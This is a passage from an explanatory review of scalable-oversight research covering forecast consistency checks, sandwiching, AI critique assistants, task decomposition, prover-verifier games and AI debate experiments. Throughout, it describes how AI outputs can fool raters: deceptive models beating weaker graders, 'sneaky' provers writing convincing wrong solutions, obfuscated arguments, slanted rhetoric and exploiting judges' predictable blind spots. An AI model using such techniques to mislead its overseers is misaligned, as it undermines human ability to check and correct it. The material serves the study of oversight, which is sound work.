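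Such failures were rare and became rarer when the engine searched further ahead. An algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. As models improve, a rater who tests a few random examples may therefore find nothing even when failures exist.

The researchers also tested how consistently two OpenAI models forecast future events. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by a wide margin.

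| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are long out of date, but one further experiment is still relevant. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, though that rise could be chance. Fixing one kind of inconsistency evidently doesn't fix them all, so a developer should use some checks only for testing, not for training.

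Passing these checks does not prove that the answers are correct. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question about probability obeys the first, second and fourth rules without knowing anything about the events. In the later comparison by Qiu and colleagues, the correlation between a consistency-based score and correctness never exceeded 0.15. Fluri and colleagues expect models to be consistent more easily when they tell the truth, but a capable model might also learn to give consistent false answers, especially if training penalised contradictions.

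### Sandwiching

These methods all need testing on cases where somebody can eventually find out the truth. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to do this, known as sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would check the results.

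Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per story question, too little to read the whole story. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes.

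| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, unaided | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but not as well as experts. They learnt to ask it for quotations they could find in the story. On exam questions, some informally checked its consistency by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between.

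They also became overconfident. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% when people could use the model, but accuracy only from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

Participants may have picked up the same mistakes from the model. On exam questions, voting added 9 points to accuracy when people worked unaided but only 3 points when everyone used the model. On story questions, voting added 1 point without the model and 9 points with it, perhaps because people could check the model's claims against the text. With four people per task, these differences are only suggestive.

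The experiment was easier than real oversight in several ways. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Their scores rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves, but the feedback also meant they didn't have to judge for themselves when a strategy was reliable. They couldn't retrain the model. The researchers also excluded one person from each group of five for outscoring the model unaided, because the design requires people who know less than the model. Bowman and colleagues presented the result as a proof of concept and did not claim that chatting with a model would be enough to supervise more capable ones.

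### From below expert level to above it

Sandwiching matters for superhuman models only if methods that work below expert level also work above it. One reason to expect this is that the participants, like experts supervising a superhuman model, depend on a model that knows more than they do and can't easily tell when it is wrong. If one method succeeded on the first attempt at many different tasks, without feedback from experts, that would be good evidence that it doesn't depend on the supervisor knowing the answer.

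Tasks that experts can mark may be unusually easy to supervise, because people have already written textbooks about them and models have learnt from those books. Experts also broadly agree on what good medical advice looks like, but they may not agree on how to judge a wholly new kind of plan. The experts' verdicts also influence which methods researchers keep. If a method leads people to accept errors that the experts miss too, researchers will count it as a success.

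The gap in ability between supervisors and the models they judge may also matter. Qiu and colleagues found that AI graders did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones as the gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Size is only a rough measure of ability, and no people took part. But the result shows that a wider gap can affect two methods in opposite ways, so testing at a single gap isn't enough. Researchers could give the same task to laypeople, students and junior specialists, and measure how quickly each method's accuracy falls as the supervisors know less.

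Researchers could test how well people supervise AI that outperforms experts by using fields where the truth doesn't depend on expert opinion. A chess game has a result, a forecast turns out right or wrong, and a computer can check a formal proof. The supervisor could record a judgment before learning the outcome. Good results would still leave doubts about supervising work such as long-term policy advice, where the outcome may take decades to appear and people may disagree about whether it was good.

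## Giving raters AI assistants and smaller questions

A rater who can't judge a whole output may still judge one claim about it, such as a bug report from an AI assistant. People can also break a task that is too large for any rater into questions small enough to answer. Developers hope to use both methods on superhuman outputs, but each leaves some errors that the rater never sees.

### What a critique changes

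The assistant reads an output and writes a critique that quotes a passage and explains what might be wrong with it. The rater then checks only that passage, lowering the score if the flaw is real and ignoring the critique otherwise. The method works only if critiques are easier to judge than the outputs they describe.

Suppose a rater has to check 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a serious flaw. The assistant points out the flaw in 80 of those 100, but it also reports a nonexistent flaw in 270 of the 900 sound answers. Only 80 of its 350 critiques, or 23%, are correct. The table shows the outcome if the rater rejects an answer only after accepting a critique of it.

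| How the rater treats critiques | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 80 | 270 |
| Judges 70% of them correctly | 56 | 81 |
| Judges 90% of them correctly | 72 | 27 |

An assistant that finds most flaws is therefore of little use to a rater who can't tell real flaws from invented ones. The rater may also read the 20 flawed answers that get no critique less carefully because the assistant has raised no objection, and so miss flaws they might have found unaided.

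### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI critiques help raters find problems in summaries of stories and articles. They trained one OpenAI model both to write summaries and to criticise them. Raters then looked for as many problems in a summary as they could, either alone or with up to eight AI critiques that they could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers had asked people to write some of the summaries with a hidden flaw, and these writers later checked which problems the raters had found.

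| Misleading summaries | Unaided raters | Raters with AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With help, the raters found many more real flaws, and the share of invalid critiques barely changed. But because they wrote more critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The raters still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

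Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect flaws in answers with their ability to explain those flaws. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models got larger. A model may therefore have information about a flaw that never reaches the rater.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers then used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

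OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to unaided ones more than 60% of the time. However, the assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers mainly helped by removing false or trivial complaints, which were most common in CriticGPT's own reviews, less common in the assisted reviews, and least common in those by unaided people.

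A critic that lists more possible bugs will catch more real ones and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picking the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Raising the bonus has much the same effect as lowering a rater's threshold for flagging harm. The researchers could adjust the balance, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

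They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so in 6% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers. Those answers may have been worse to begin with, in which case the flagging was useful, but the critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to mark down good answers.

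The code in these experiments was short, and each bug was in one place. McAleese and colleagues did not test flaws spread across many lines, or check whether training on assisted ratings produced a better model. They warn that critics may introduce new biases while removing some human ones. If every rater uses the same critic, they could all miss the same flaws.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

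An AI assistant may be more accurate than the rater overall but less accurate on some cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking project at Google DeepMind that used this difference. The AI split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The project repeated this process 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as the AI's answer, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

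The researchers tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, with careful human fact-checks as the ground truth. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to online workers. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
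|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain sentences sent to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The combination beat both people and AI, but it could not correct the AI's confident mistakes. These figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and that no person reviewed roughly 125 of those wrong verdicts. Even if people had judged every uncertain sentence correctly, total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. This matters for rare outputs because an AI might confidently pass a kind of error it had never encountered. A developer could also have people review a random sample of the confident verdicts, though a small sample would probably miss very rare errors.

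The project also compared nine ways of showing the AI's work to raters. The talk *Scalable Oversight* explains that the aim was to help raters when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Only one version, which showed search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly did both. Among the uncertain sentences, it raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

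When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they were 86% accurate on questions the AI got right but did worse than unassisted raters on those it got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns about this kind of deference, saying that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always accept it. Raters who see only quotations have to draw their own conclusions, and the quotations can still be useful when the AI has misread them.

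The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of workers. Individual raters' unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and a display that included verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the assisted ones from a later round open to returning workers. In the final round, the combination of AI and unaided people reached 90.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which may slightly overstate the combination's accuracy.

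### When research makes raters surer of a wrong answer

Raters can still miss an AI's errors when they have time to check its answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

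The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. This was partly because many of the suggestions were poor. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions on questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

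On average, participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers also rose after they did their own research, though less than their confidence in its right answers. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

A rater can sometimes reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a rater starts out 75% sure that the AI's answer is right, and research turns up an objection to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The rater should become 79% sure after finding no objection and drop to 50% after finding one. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should then fall from 75% to about 71%. It rose in the experiment, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to supporting evidence. Alternatively, online sources may have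 been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

The same paper offers another explanation for some of the gains that Bowman and colleagues found when people answered exam questions with a chatbot. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others from four options will score about 57%, as unaided participants did. If they instead defer to a model that is right on 66% of the questions they don't know, they will score about 80%. Bowman's participants scored 75% with the chatbot, so they could have done this well without any skill at spotting the model's errors.

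This calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people don't know, which is probably too generous. Some direct evidence supports the explanation, since participants exchanged more messages with the model on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). But hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't fit the story questions in the same project, because participants had no time to read the stories and could rarely have known the answers.

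Deferring in this way offers no protection against a superhuman model, because a rater who never knows the answer is only as accurate as the model. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that teams of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The Google DeepMind project succeeded by finding cases where people were still better, and there may be few of those among superhuman outputs.

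### Breaking a task into parts

If people can't judge a task even with an assistant, they may be able to judge its parts. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones:

1. A person splits a hard question into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
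3. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person uses copies of the new model to tackle harder questions.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, applies a similar idea to evaluation. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge, such as checking whether a source supports a claim. Raters use these assistants to evaluate harder outputs, and developers train the next model on the resulting ratings. That model can then help raters evaluate even harder outputs. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of this process, and say they don't know whether critiques can make the later steps work.

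Both proposals assume that people can split up a task without losing anything important. Suppose an AI writes a report recommending that a town build a flood barrier. Raters divide it into 200 factual claims, ten of which are false, and check each one separately. If they catch 90% of the false claims and wrongly reject 2% of the true ones, then on average they will miss one false claim and reject about four true ones.

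If raters detect 90% of false claims, their chance of catching all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For a 90% chance of catching them all, they would have to detect about 99% of false claims. Having a second person check every claim would achieve this if the two people's errors were independent, because only 1% of false claims would get past both. It would also double the work and raise the number of false alarms to seven or eight.

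Errors can do more damage when one answer depends on others. Suppose a question is split into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten more, for a total of 111 answers including the final one. If each step introduces an error 1% of the time and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right only 33% of the time. If the people combining the answers catch 80% of the errors that reach them, this rises to about 79%. Splitting up a question therefore requires checks along the way, or enough extra evidence that one mistake doesn't change the conclusion.

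In iterated amplification, errors can also pass from one round to the next, because step 3 trains the new model on the combined answers, including any mistakes in them. If people and models consistently make the same mistake, the new model will learn it and repeat it on harder questions, where people are less likely to notice it.

Some flaws don't appear in any single claim. The flood report might give the barrier's costs in 2020 prices and its benefits in 2026 prices. Both figures could be accurate, but comparing them would make the barrier look better value than it is. The report might also describe only towns where barriers worked, or leave out a cheaper option. Checking every pair of claims would reveal the mismatched prices but not the missing option. A report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, which would take about 330 hours to check at a minute each.

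A model trained only on claim-by-claim ratings could learn to write reports in which every claim is accurate but the conclusion is wrong. Raters could therefore add questions about the whole report, such as which alternatives it leaves out. AI assistants may help, since most of the AI critiques in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues pointed out something missing from a summary. But the rater and the AI in that experiment could compare the summary with the original text, and no such text lists everything that belongs in a flood report.

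### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to write outputs that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. They first showed that a model can lose legibility when it is rewarded only for correct answers. Trained this way on primary-school maths problems, their model began solving each problem in several ways, and later wrote largely unintelligible solutions that still ended in the right answer. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these optimised solutions.

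Their remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. Both learn from problems with known answers, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In a "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
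3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

The sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier, and the next round of training corrects them. Ideally, the verifier eventually accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every incorrect one that a sneaky prover can write. The helpful prover then has to write so that errors are easy to see.

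To test whether this also helps people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, although the trained model solved many more problems. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot that the researchers say may have had design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors, which could help train critics but would be dangerous if misused.

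These results are encouraging because no person rated the solutions during training. But the contractors could presumably have solved primary-school problems themselves, given more time. A rater of superhuman work would lack the necessary knowledge, and may make different mistakes from someone who only runs out of time. The method is also sensitive to the gap in training compute between the models. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but not when it had a ten-thousandth or the same amount.

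The legible model also gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. A developer might well choose the less legible model to avoid that loss.

Kim and Lee avoid it by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time on test problems.

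| Small model, maths test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained for correctness only | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and legible | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check its solutions. They also note that the single model may have scored low partly because it had no chance to reason before writing the solution. The translated version may not show how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable if a rater only wants to know whether a solution is right, because a proof's validity does not depend on how the model found it, but it is less reassuring if the rater wants to know why a model recommended something.

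### What long use of assistants does to raters

All these methods rely on people who can still tell a good critique from a bad one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that long use of AI wears this ability away. They focus mainly on people who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask for approval along the way. Their argument builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they are needed.

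Mitchell and colleagues think this could become a cycle. Tired or unpractised supervisors approve plans that merely sound good. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which encourage even less scrutiny. Training on ratings rewards misleading outputs in the same way, but here the rater also gets worse over time.

The evidence for the cycle is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and reduced vigilance, programmers' own accounts of losing focus, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this measures how accurately raters judge outputs after months of using an assistant. The raters in the Google DeepMind project got better with practice, but they worked for hours rather than months, and many had no assistant.

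One objection is that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not proof that it will fail. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They reply that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust an AI more because it gives one. Jain and colleagues' results support this reply, since adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence made raters less accurate where the AI was wrong.

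A third objection is that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues respond that training on human preferences can't reliably produce such AI if raters have stopped checking. That reply is weaker where developers can train on verifiable rewards instead.

Lost skill may also be easier to detect and restore than the argument implies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, notes that people who lose a skill do worse on assessments they used to pass, and that the obvious remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. This works less well for people who learnt their job with AI from the start, because they may never have acquired the skill and so would have no earlier score to compare.

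Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors that show whether supervisors are still paying attention. They also suggest that people record their own verdict before seeing the AI's. This should reduce deference to the AI, and it gives the developer an ongoing measure of how well people judge without help. But users may dislike systems that make them work harder, and managers could use records of attention to monitor staff.

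Raters can record a useful verdict before reading the assistant's critique only if they can judge the output unaided. A programmer can decide whether a short function works, but someone reviewing a superhuman chip design may have nothing useful to record. Practicing without AI would maintain their ability to judge ordinary designs but would not enable them to judge this one.

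## Letting AIs argue in front of the rater

A rater who can't judge a chip design alone may still be able to follow two AIs arguing about it. A single AI can overlook a flaw or invent one, and the rater may never find out. The rater is more likely to find out if a second AI is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

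### How a debate works

Two AIs, usually copies of the same model, give opposing answers to a question. They then take turns making short statements, which might give a reason, quote a source or object to the other's last point. After a fixed number of turns, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other mislead the judge. In training, developers reward the winner, so the model learns to argue in whatever way wins.

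The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The sales ledger with a billion entries shows how this could work. Suppose one AI, Alice, gives a false total and the other, Bob, objects. Alice must then state the total of each half of the ledger. If these add up to her false total, at least one of them must also be false. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After 30 splits she has to state the value of a single entry, which the judge can look up. The judge has checked 30 additions and one entry instead of a billion entries. If Alice had told the truth, all her subtotals would have been correct and Bob's objections would not have exposed an error.

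Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge may ask it questions. In many experiments the assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be correct 50% of the time.

### What the theory assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to make their claim precise. A judge who works alone and can do only quick computations can settle the problems in P. If one AI supplies proofs for the judge to check, the same judge can settle the problems in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes. Most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

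A typical PSPACE problem asks whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Nobody knows a general way to prove this briefly, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every possible defence. In a debate, Alice moves first and claims she can force a win, and Bob plays the best defence he can find. If both play perfectly, one game settles the question, and the judge only has to check who won.

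Playing a debate perfectly may require unlimited computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation and a dishonest one gains no advantage from having exponentially more (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

The theorems need a judge who never makes a mistake. In the original result, the judge is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Later analyses include people, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that these analyses treat a person's judgements as correct by definition. The theorems therefore show how a few human judgements could be enough to judge a very large task, but not whether those judgements would be correct.

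People can judge single steps poorly. The same paper describes a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Unlike a ledger entry, which has one correct reading, some steps leave room for reasonable disagreement, such as whether 40 years of flood records are enough to support a forecast.

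### Errors that neither debater can find

The ledger debate also works because Bob can always tell which half is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice gives a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob knows the conclusion is false because he has solved the problem another way, but he can't find the bad step. If he challenges a step at random, he will probably pick a sound one and lose. Alice may not know where the error is either. The judge can't accept Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, sound argument.

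In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which is that producing a long, subtly flawed argument can be much easier than finding its flaw. This weakens the claim that lies are hard to defend.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial solution. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

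In the example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being sound. If errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. Bob can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the error, and Alice can't correct his estimates unless she knows more than he does about particular steps.

The method's guarantee requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The 1,000-step argument isn't stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance that the whole argument is sound from 37% to 90%. An honest prover would have to find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and some true conclusions may not have one.

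### Early trials with people

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make human judges significantly more accurate on questions about long passages. Julian Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023 with skilled human debaters, who could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Many of the judges' errors in consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AIs helped both people and weaker AI judges, again with a hidden passage.

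Hiding the passage from the judge makes these results less relevant to superhuman outputs. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding quotations. A rater judging a superhuman chip design may be able to see the whole design and still not understand it.

### 507 judgements in October 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments without hidden passages. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments that most people know little about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a wrong general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never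 existed.

Each judge picked the statement they thought was true and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. Some judges then discussed the debate with other people or with two AIs.

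| Condition | Accuracy before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
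| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

After correction for multiple tests, only plain debate and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results afterwards from the answers of judges in the debate and discussion conditions, so they are not separate experiments.

The rise of 16 points is good evidence that debate changed people's minds in the right direction on balance, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two options. The percentages imply that this condition had 92 judges, so the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Because accuracy started at only 41.3%, it would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had just confused people until they guessed at random.

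Consultancy is a useful comparison, but its judges started 10 points higher, so random guessing would not have improved their score. The final difference of about 9 points between the two conditions could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Consultancy did make judges more confident without making them more accurate.

Confidence after a debate was more informative. In the combined debate and discussion data, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgements reached that level of confidence. A developer could keep these judgements and send the other outputs elsewhere, but 75% accuracy is still a poor standard for approving a dangerous output. People who were less confident before the debate appeared to gain slightly more from it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

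The task was simpler than supervising a superhuman model. It was difficult because the facts were unfamiliar rather than because it required long chains of reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. The debaters also had not been trained to win. Such training might make honest debaters clearer, but it could also make dishonest ones more persuasive.

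### How much slanted rhetoric moves judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how well people resist a debater who tries to exploit their biases. The researchers generated debates about four detective stories, with one AI accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They then rewrote only one side's speeches in a slanted style. The slanted speeches accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the real culprit.

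The slanted rhetoric moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a judge would otherwise back the truth 60% of the time, this shift would raise that to about 69% when the honest side used the rhetoric and lower it to about 51% when the dishonest side did. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric tested ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, all in the same direction, but none was statistically significant on its own.

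The experiment may overstate the danger in two ways. The researchers screened the rewritten debates with six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model's verdict towards the slanted side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, whereas in a real debate a good opponent might expose the new rhetoric. But the experiment may also understate the danger, because these debaters only followed written instructions on style. A debater that learns from millions of verdicts could find techniques that work much better.

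### Blind spots and juries

A judge's errors do more damage when a debater can predict them. Suppose the judge in the ledger example misreads one entry in 1,000, and all of the misread entries are refunds recorded in an unusual format. A judge who looked up entries at random would be wrong 0.1% of the time. But Alice can choose to lie about one of those refunds. Bob's challenges will then lead the judge to that entry, and the judge will confirm the false value. Bob can try to explain the format, but this only helps if the judge understands him.

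Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, which shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a problem researchers call judge hacking. The analysis suggests that using several judges with different weaknesses might reduce the risk.

Suppose each judge's blind spots cover 1% of all claims and are independent of the other judges' blind spots. A majority of three would be wrong on about 0.03% of claims, or 300,000 entries in a ledger of a billion. A majority of seven would be wrong on about 340. A liar who knew which entries those were could still win, but they would be much harder to find. Adding judges doesn't help with blind spots that all of them share.

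The results for people in the table fit this suggestion fairly well, since voting gave the highest accuracy and discussion added little or nothing. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, prompting some members with a correct general belief and others with a wrong one. On panels of three copies of the same model, when a judge with the correct belief was alone in the minority after the debate, it gave up the right answer in 25.8% of discussions, while a lone judge with the wrong belief switched to the right answer in only 17.7%. Requiring these panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

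Diverse panels of seven AI judges did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels combined different models with different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. Going from three judges to seven didn't significantly change any panel's final accuracy. The debaters argued for fixed statements and never searched for claims that a particular jury would misjudge, so the experiment didn't properly test whether juries prevent judge hacking.

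### When a weaker AI is the judge

People can't read the millions of debates that training might require, so developers would like a weaker but trusted AI to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight AI judges. The table covers six of these judges, none of which were given a prompt about what to believe.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
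| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
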